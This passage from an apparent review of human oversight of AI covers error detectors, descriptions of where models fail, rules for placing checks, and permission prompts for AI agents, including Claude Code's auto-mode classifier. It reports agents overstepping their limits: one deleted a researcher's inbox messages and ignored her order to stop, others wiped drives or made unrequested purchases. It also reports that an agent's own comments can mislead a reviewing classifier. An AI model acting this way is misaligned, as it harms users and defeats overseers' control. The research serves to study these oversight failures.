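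Single reviews matched only 20% to 40% of the planted errors on average, depending on the model and its instructions. Between 65% and 79% of the problems they reported did not match a planted error, though some of these may have been real errors that nobody had planted. For a document with five planted errors, GPT-5.4 reported roughly seven problems, about two of which matched. A program did the matching and could credit a review for pointing to the right line even if the review described a different problem.

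GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, which are the closest equivalent to the omissions in the company summaries. Marks on omissions were the most helpful part of the Accenture tool, but they might also be the hardest for a real product to provide.

The reader in the invented example finds five-sixths of marked errors and a quarter of unmarked ones. Marks would help this reader find more errors only if the detector marked more than about 26% of all errors. If the reader looked only at marked passages, the detector would need to mark at least 48%. Some of Song's single reviews would fall short of the 26% threshold and all would fall short of 48%, but the best pair of reviews would meet both.

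Detectors do better in some other settings. In a smaller test on 12 news articles, Song pooled six reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4, which together found 86% of the errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for research papers found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Human researchers checked 316 problems it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 83%. Song's tests used models from early 2026, so newer ones may find more errors.

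A detector also has to mark the right words. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 texts in which people had marked false or unsupported passages. The best methods scored about 0.5 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a detector marks all the wrong words and no others. Much of the disagreement between the methods and the annotators was over where a passage began or ended. GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 74.9% of the passages. Another model judged that the annotators had been wrong to mark most of the passages GPT-5-mini missed. Many of the other missed passages contained subtle errors, such as claims slightly broader than the source supported, which readers are also likely to overlook.

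A detector's results on one kind of text may not carry over to another. One detector scored 0.87 on questions from the collection it was trained on, but only 0.44 on questions from a different collection. A company would therefore have to test a detector on its own documents to know how much to trust the unmarked text.

Designers can reduce missed errors by marking passages at a lower level of suspicion, but the extra false alarms can cause alarm fatigue. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) warn in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* that users may then miss more problems than they would with a less sensitive detector.

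Better detection may not help as much as these figures suggest. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without marks, while others saw marks based on three human translators' corrections, a trained error detector or the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements.

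Translators with marks corrected 16% to 20% more of the serious errors than those without. But the human-made marks were only modestly better than the automatic ones, and the translators didn't find them noticeably more useful. This suggests that the human help at Accenture may have mattered less than it seems, although each group had only six translators.

The amount of editing also differed between translators with and without marks. Italian translators changed between 12% and 16% of the text with marks and 5% without, while Dutch translators changed between 9% and 11% with marks and 14% without. Each of these groups had only three people, so personal habits could explain the differences.

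Most translators said the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others noticed that some errors were unmarked, so they ignored the marks and checked every sentence. This protects against wrongly trusting unmarked sentences, but it means the marks can't save time.

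## Telling users where a system tends to fail: experiments with behaviour descriptions

Confidence displays and error detectors depend on some sign of doubt or inconsistency, and many wrong answers have none. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, then had a language model label a sample of the wrong answers. Only 19% of the sample expressed doubt or offered an alternative, and the share was 13% when a second model did the labelling. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that no signal that takes little compute to get from a single answer identified errors well (AUC at most 0.68).

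Even when an answer expresses no uncertainty, a user can ask how often the system has been wrong on similar cases. Suppose a law firm finds that a chatbot's citations to the country's highest court are nearly always real, but one in five of its citations to local courts is invented. A lawyer who knows this, and not just the chatbot's overall accuracy, can check the local court citations first.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) uses the term "behaviour description" for information about how an AI performs on a particular kind of case, such as how often or in what way it fails. The accuracy figures come from tests of the system, not from the model's own probabilities, so they can be low even when the model assigns its answer a high probability.

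### Reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions with 225 online workers (before exclusions) in the United States. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorted satellite images into ten types, or identified birds from ten species. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 worked with a simulated AI, and about 25 worked with the AI and were also given behaviour descriptions.

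Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but did badly on two groups of five.

| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

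The descriptions appeared beside the ten items in the groups where the AI was weak. They gave either the AI's accuracy for that type of item, such as 20%, or how often it confused the two classes. All participants who worked with the AI had read that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%).

People who had the AI with descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher on the reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points higher on the birds. People who had the AI without descriptions did not score reliably higher than people working alone on either task. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a reliable difference.

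However, overall scores on each of the three tasks did not differ reliably between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them. This comparison matters most, but with about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The results for single groups of items suggest two ways descriptions can help. First, people correct the failures they have read about. On the woodpeckers, people who had only the AI did worse than people working alone, because they followed its wrong answers. People who also had descriptions did significantly better than those with only the AI, so the descriptions seem to have prevented this harm.

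People with descriptions also seemed to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. On ordinary reviews, they scored about 20.5 points higher than people working alone, compared with about 13.5 points higher for people who had the AI but no descriptions, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Cabrera and colleagues had not expected people to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, and suggest that it seems more reliable there once people can attribute its errors to a few known groups of items. If so, descriptions lead people to follow the AI less where it is weak and more where it is strong.

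The descriptions did not help with the weak groups of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong, since people can barely tell fake reviews from real ones. But a review has only two possible labels, so someone told that the AI is right 20% of the time can choose the opposite label and be right 80% of the time. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer in both weak groups would have given 26 right answers out of 30, while participants in every condition averaged fewer than 22. Lai and Tan's participants also failed to work out what an accuracy of 50% meant for them. Advice to choose the opposite answer might work better than a percentage, but Cabrera and colleagues did not test this.

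The design made the descriptions easy to use because they appeared next to the items they applied to. Participants did not have to remember them or recognize the groups where the system tends to fail. A third of the items came from these groups, which is far more than most users would encounter.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing a known weakness is often slow or unreliable. In earlier interviews, practitioners said that repairing one failure often caused others, and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find. The researchers see behaviour descriptions as a way to work with an imperfect system in the meantime. They recommend keeping the descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, to avoid alarm fatigue.

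### Finding the weak spots automatically

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups and simulated the AI's errors. With a real system, someone has to discover where it fails. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this and turned the results into lessons for users. Their main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The method has five steps:

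1. People judge some of the photographs with and without the AI. The researchers record their answers and when they choose to use the AI's, then estimate what people would do with the remaining photographs.
2. A separate model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm looks for regions, or clusters of similar photographs, where people would make fewer errors if they always used the AI or always ignored it. Each region must be large enough to be worth teaching, and the same advice must suit most of the photographs in it.
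4. A language model describes each region, using captions of photographs inside and outside it. The algorithm then finds an outside photograph that fits the description well and an inside one that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to account for both.
5. Users take a lesson on each region. They judge a photograph, learn whether they and the AI were right, and read the description and the advice. They also see more examples and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. Users later repeat the lessons they got wrong.

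In the third step, the algorithm scores each region by how many errors the advice would prevent, compared with what people already do, so it skips weaknesses that people already handle well. The fourth step needs revisions because the first description can miss a feature that defines the region. For example, the first description of a region of empty highways at night did not mention the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The description also fitted a photograph of a busy street at night, which lay outside the region, so the revised version specified uncongested highways.

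Mozannar and colleagues then tested the lessons with about 50 people per condition. In a second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw advice to use or ignore the AI beside each case.

| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
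| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points compared with support from the AI alone (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People who had taken the lessons also used the AI's answer more often and decided faster. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Advice on each case may have done harm there, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.10).

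It isn't clear that the descriptions produced the gain on the traffic lights. Another group, which practised on examples and learned the right answers but received no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The group with descriptions scored 82.6%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Many of the descriptions were also too vague to guide anyone. One covered city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather, which fits a large share of road photographs. Practice with feedback may therefore explain much of the benefit.

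The lessons also had to improve on a simpler behaviour description. Before starting, all participants saw a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and on several types of case. For the exam questions, the card listed 86% for psychology and sociology but 43% for machine learning, so even people who took no lessons knew some of GPT-3.5's weak subjects. Mozannar and colleagues add that many of GPT-3.5's explanations already expressed uncertainty, and that people knew much less than the AI. Someone who rightly ignores the AI on a hard question may therefore still have to guess.

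### Why the lessons on a language model failed

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure on the exam questions. They first checked whether GPT-3.5's errors formed patterns, using two measures for each kind of question. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in that kind, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. They found such patterns. For example, two health subjects met this threshold and together contained 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors on health questions.

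The descriptions were weaker. Stringham and colleagues used a language model to score, from 1 to 5, how well automatic descriptions matched known patterns. Mozannar and colleagues' method scored at most 3.25. A much simpler method, which gives a language model all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common, scored up to 4.47.

Stringham and colleagues argued that final accuracy was the wrong measure of the lessons. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the original descriptions, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen people became better at predicting when the AI would fail. So people can learn a language model's weaknesses even if this doesn't help them answer the questions. In everyday use, they could look up the answer or ask someone else when they expect the AI to fail.

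The improvement was uneven. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics. It fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, although GPT-3.5 answered fewer than half the questions correctly in both subjects. No description named either subject. Stringham and colleagues think people matched the questions to descriptions that didn't apply. People may also have assumed that a subject was safe because no description warned against it, much as readers may trust unmarked text.

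The study had no comparison group without lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

### An extra click where the AI is weak

A designer can also use a system's track record to decide where to slow people down. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 100 people in the United States, who answered MMLU questions on four subjects and could click a button to see an older OpenAI model's answer. The researchers had lowered the model's accuracy in two subjects so that it would vary more between subjects.

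Everyone first took a quiz with five questions per subject. For 53 participants, a second button then appeared in any subject where they had scored higher than the AI. A message beside it asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction, and gave the AI's expected score out of ten and their own. The other 47 never saw the second button.

| Subject | AI's accuracy | People who got the second button (of 53) | Correct, group without second button | Correct, group with second button |
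|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

People in the group with the second button looked at the AI's answers significantly less often in all four subjects, and their accuracy did not change significantly in any of them. The drop in biology is surprising because nobody saw the second button there. They would have gained from using the AI more in that subject, since they got 67% of questions right and the AI got 90%. When asked afterwards, they estimated that the AI would get only 55% of biology questions right, compared with an estimate of 60% in the other group.

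Warnings about weak subjects can therefore discourage people from using an AI where it is strong. This is the opposite of what Cabrera and colleagues found. The difference may be due to what participants learned about the AI's strengths. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall, while Collins and colleagues showed them figures only for subjects in which the AI had done worse than they had. A designer who lists a system's weak subjects should probably list its strong ones too.

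### A rule for placing checks

A behaviour description gives the user an estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. Whether to check the answer also depends on what the check costs and what it can achieve. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

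*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for deciding which fields of a scanned document a person should review. Accepting a field without review has an expected loss of p × L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + r × L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong afterwards. Review is better when its expected loss is smaller. If reviewers find a share d of the errors and introduce none, r equals p × (1 − d), which gives the rule above. Using one threshold for all fields would therefore be a mistake, since a wrong account number can cost far more than a misspelt street name.

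In this invented example, a user has 100 answers from an AI. Sixty are of a kind the AI usually gets right, and they contain 3 errors (5%). The other 40 are of a kind it often gets wrong, and they contain 12 errors (30%). Checking an answer takes 6 minutes and always finds any error, and the user loses 60 minutes for each error they miss. Under the rule, the user should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so they should check the 40 and skip the 60.

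| Answers checked | Errors found | Minutes spent checking | Minutes of loss avoided | Net gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen at random | 6 (average) | 240 | 360 | 120 |
| The 40 in the weak group | 12 | 240 | 720 | 480 |
| All 100 | 15 | 600 | 900 | 300 |

A user who knows where the AI is weak finds twice as many errors with the same 40 checks. If the user labels every answer with its group's error rate, the labels have an AUC of 0.74, almost as high as that of the probabilities from the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. But 28 of the 40 answers in the weak group are right, so the label is a reason to check those answers rather than reject them.

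The weak group has a coverage of 80% and an error ratio of 0.43, as Stringham and colleagues define these measures. The ratio is below their threshold of 0.5, even though checking the group is clearly worthwhile. They acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the stakes.

The result also depends on what share of errors the checks catch. If they catch only half, the threshold rises to 20%. Checking the weak group still gains 120 minutes, but checking everything now loses 150. If users can't recognize an error even when they look for it, as with the fake reviews, d is close to zero and no description makes a check worthwhile.

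If looking up a citation takes the lawyer 3 minutes and always exposes an invented one, and filing an invented one wastes 10 hours, checking saves time on average whenever more than one citation in 200 is invented. The lawyer should look up all ten, whichever courts they come from.

The burden of checking can also change during the day. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that while a person checks one output, the rest of their work has to wait. As the backlog grows, each minute of checking delays more work, so a check is justified only when the risk of error is higher.

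Reviewers may not follow the rule closely even when they know how much time checks take and missed errors waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts written by AI. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. It used too few partial checks, which a behaviour description would help to direct, though it lost little time as a result on these drafts.

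### Error patterns that go out of date

A behaviour description is less useful the more the system in use differs from the one tested, and error patterns change from model to model. Stringham and colleagues found five types of school mathematics problem worth teaching users about for GPT-3.5, but only one for GPT-4o. Someone who had learned all five would check some answers unnecessarily after switching to GPT-4o.

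The main weakness of current models seems to be vision. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. A user who learned in 2023 to distrust a chatbot's arithmetic should now often worry more about what it reads or counts in a picture.

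Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the questions included an image, so the 73% does not describe everyday use. The figure also combines 18 models that differ a great deal. The researchers wrote four similar versions of each question, and the table shows how often a model would answer all four correctly on each of four attempts.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Vision |
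|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.0% | 52.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 4.1% |

Between two versions of Claude Fable, the vision score doubled while reasoning and language barely changed. A warning about images would suit either version, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which does about as well on vision as on reasoning and language. Of the two weakest models, GPT-6 Luna is better at reasoning than at mathematics, while the reverse is true of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each score is based on 18 to 51 sets of questions, so small differences mean little.

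The pattern can change even within one model. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its score on mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A setting that a user might not notice had turned mathematics from the model's strongest area into one weaker than vision.

Users can't easily replace an outdated description with their own sense of what is hard. On the questions Kelly and colleagues collected, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and algorithms, while the models showed the opposite order. Anthis and colleagues argue that a tool can fail in unfamiliar ways and still be easy to use if people can learn the pattern. Their example is the calculator, which is nothing like a person but behaves predictably.

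However, narrow patterns of failure may be hard to learn. When one of the 12 best models failed one version of a question, it only weakly predicted failure on the other three. In most sets of four where such a model made any error, it failed just one version. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but almost never failed the others. A broad description such as "often miscounts objects in images" can therefore help users decide which kinds of task to check, but success on a very similar question is weak evidence that an answer is right.

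Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their tests after each update and give users new descriptions. This requires test cases with known answers, and the method of Mozannar and colleagues would also need new records of how people use the updated model. Without new tests, the law firm's advice could become harmful. If a new model invents more citations to the highest court, lawyers who learned to check only the local ones will miss them.

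## Asking for approval before an AI agent acts: permission prompts and user-written rules

A person who knows where a chatbot tends to fail can check the risky answers before using them. An AI agent leaves less time to check because it acts instead of answering. A lawyer's agent might search for earlier court decisions, write the brief, delete old drafts, email the client and file the brief with the court, and any of these steps can do harm before the lawyer reads anything. Designers add checkpoints, where the software pauses until the user approves a command, a purchase or a whole plan.

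The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Approving an action requires a different judgment from checking an answer. The user has to decide whether the action is safe and whether it falls within what they asked for. A payment that goes through correctly is still a mistake if the user never wanted it. Agents can also send dozens of requests in a session, most of them harmless, which can lead users to approve them without scrutiny, a tendency called approval fatigue.

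### An experiment with three permission designs

In August 2026, Yan tested three ways of giving permission with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Examples included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

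The three groups gave permission in different ways:

- **Approval of each action:** participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic screening:** a language model had judged each action in advance. It let eight run and passed ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones.
- **User-written rules:** before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

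| | Approval of each action | Automatic screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 97 of 245 (39.6%) |
| Overreaching actions approved, of those shown in a prompt | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

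Asking about every action did help. Participants in that group approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They were much better at telling the two apart than people in the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues were at telling good advice from bad. But the average participant still approved nearly three of the seven overreaching actions. Some of these approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants did. However, 12 let it read recent bank transactions, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

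After adjustment for the actions and their order, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic screening (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple tests. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved could be due to chance.

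The rules gave little protection mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, because a single rule had to cover very different actions. The spending rule applied both to the airport ride, which the user had requested, and to the lounge pass. "Never" rules also blocked 11 required actions. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even for private information, where both of the day's actions were overreach and "never" would not have blocked anything they needed. Yan suggests narrower rules, based for example on the recipient or the amount of money, but did not test them.

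### Comparing the approval rates

People's rules determined which prompts they saw, so the 66.8% approval rate for overreaching actions in the last row of the table is not clean evidence that writing rules made people more lenient. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information received no prompt about private messages. The remaining prompts went to people who had chosen "ask", who may have been more willing to approve such actions anyway. The approval rate could therefore rise even if nobody's judgment had changed.

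This selection can't explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 of the 245 overreaching actions without a prompt. Even if participants would have rejected all 46 when asked, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. The share of all overreaching actions that each design blocked is the fairer measure, because every participant faced the same seven. This measure shows which design protected people better, but not which feature of the design was responsible.

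Even this comparison was not fully randomized. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the people recruited before that change, only 16 of whom were in the rules group, the rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approval of each action, so the late recruits do not explain the result.

Participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone had said whether the assistant should take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. People in the rules group later received prompts for 56 overreaching actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Yet participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

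The results for automatic screening suggest that fewer and more relevant prompts are not enough. Seven of the ten prompts in that group concerned overreach, but participants approved 46.1% of those seven. They saw the same neutral description of each action as the other groups. Prompts might work better if they also pointed out that the user had not asked for the action, but Yan did not test this either.

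The session put nobody's own money or messages at risk, so people might be more careful with their own accounts. But they might be less careful after weeks of use, because a session of about 11 minutes and 18 actions is too short to cause much approval fatigue.

### What happens in everyday use

Programmers have used agents longer than most people, and their experience shows other ways approval fails. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had done harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting a program with placeholders. The rest described security flaws and demonstrations of possible attacks. Of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

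Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the software asked for approval but gave too little information for a sound decision (a few reports had both problems). A prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, and even a careful user could not spot the danger from the prompt, because it does not show what is in the script.

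These numbers do not measure how often approval fails, because people seldom publicly report a harmful command they stopped. User review was also the least common of the three causes the researchers counted. Model mistakes played a part in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs the model's commands played a part in 218.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

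People look more closely at requests that seem risky, which is sensible as long as they can recognize the risky ones. Seventy-seven percent said they do so when the agent wants to write or delete files or gain more control over the computer, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Time pressure can override this caution. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would not read anything, and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

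Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Some proposed systems learn which actions to allow from a user's past decisions, so a user who clicked "approve" fifty times without reading would train such a system to stop requesting approval. The researchers also recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone, since practitioners said this affects their decisions but prompts often leave it unclear.

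### Replacing prompts with an automatic check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before changing any file or running any command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting in which software makes these decisions for the user (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the main reason and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the reported figure was 97%.

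A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A better measure of care is how often people reject the other 3%.

In auto mode, actions that only read files and edits within the user's project run without any check because they do little damage or are easy to reverse. A language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favors blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the case again with more reasoning. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

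The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's comments. Anthropic removed the comments so that they could not lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action. When engineers included them, along with the results of the agent's earlier actions, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. An agent's account of its own actions may therefore mislead an automated reviewer, much as written explanations have misled people.

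In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan's participants had to make much the same judgment about whether an action was part of the task.

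Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary permission prompt, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

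This is strong evidence that routine prompts protect people poorly, though Anthropic ran the comparison to evaluate its own product. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the test is less informative about overreach, where the action itself may look ordinary. Yan also cites an independent stress test in which automatic permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

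Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

Anthropic gives other reasons for the change. Many people had already stopped using the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode also lets the agent work for hours without interruption, and business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still advises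 people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When more requests mean less safety

In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) uses a simulation, not a study of human reviewers, to work out what follows if attention declines in this way.

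The model has 125 possible actions by a coding agent, which Turan labelled as safe, in need of approval, or too dangerous ever to take. Software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

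Dangerous actions run without review if the software sends too few actions to the reviewer, and go unnoticed if it sends so many that the reviewer gets tired. The table compares the safest setting with sending every action for review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when everything is sent |
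|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An unnecessary request takes the reviewer a few seconds to answer and makes them less likely to catch the next dangerous action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of them dangerous. If the software asks the reviewer to approve 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous actions they see, they stop 2.4 on average. If it asks about all 200 and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30%, they stop only 1.2 on average.

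The percentages in the table are not a guide to real systems, because Turan chose mostly hard cases and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, whereas most requests in ordinary work are harmless. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire.

The model also overestimates fresh reviewers by assuming that they catch everything. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue increased the misses, but most would have occurred without it. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore have limited benefit unless the remaining ones also became easier to judge.

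### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can ask for approval less often if the user approves a plan before it starts. People seem to look at plans more critically than at single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. A rejection may not mean that the user found an error, though, since people may change their minds after seeing the plan.

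In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well 248 participants oversaw an AI agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote each plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied whether participants took part in the planning, the execution or both.

Participants could repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

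Experienced developers don't always read plans closely either. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could undo the changes. One person spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes of work.

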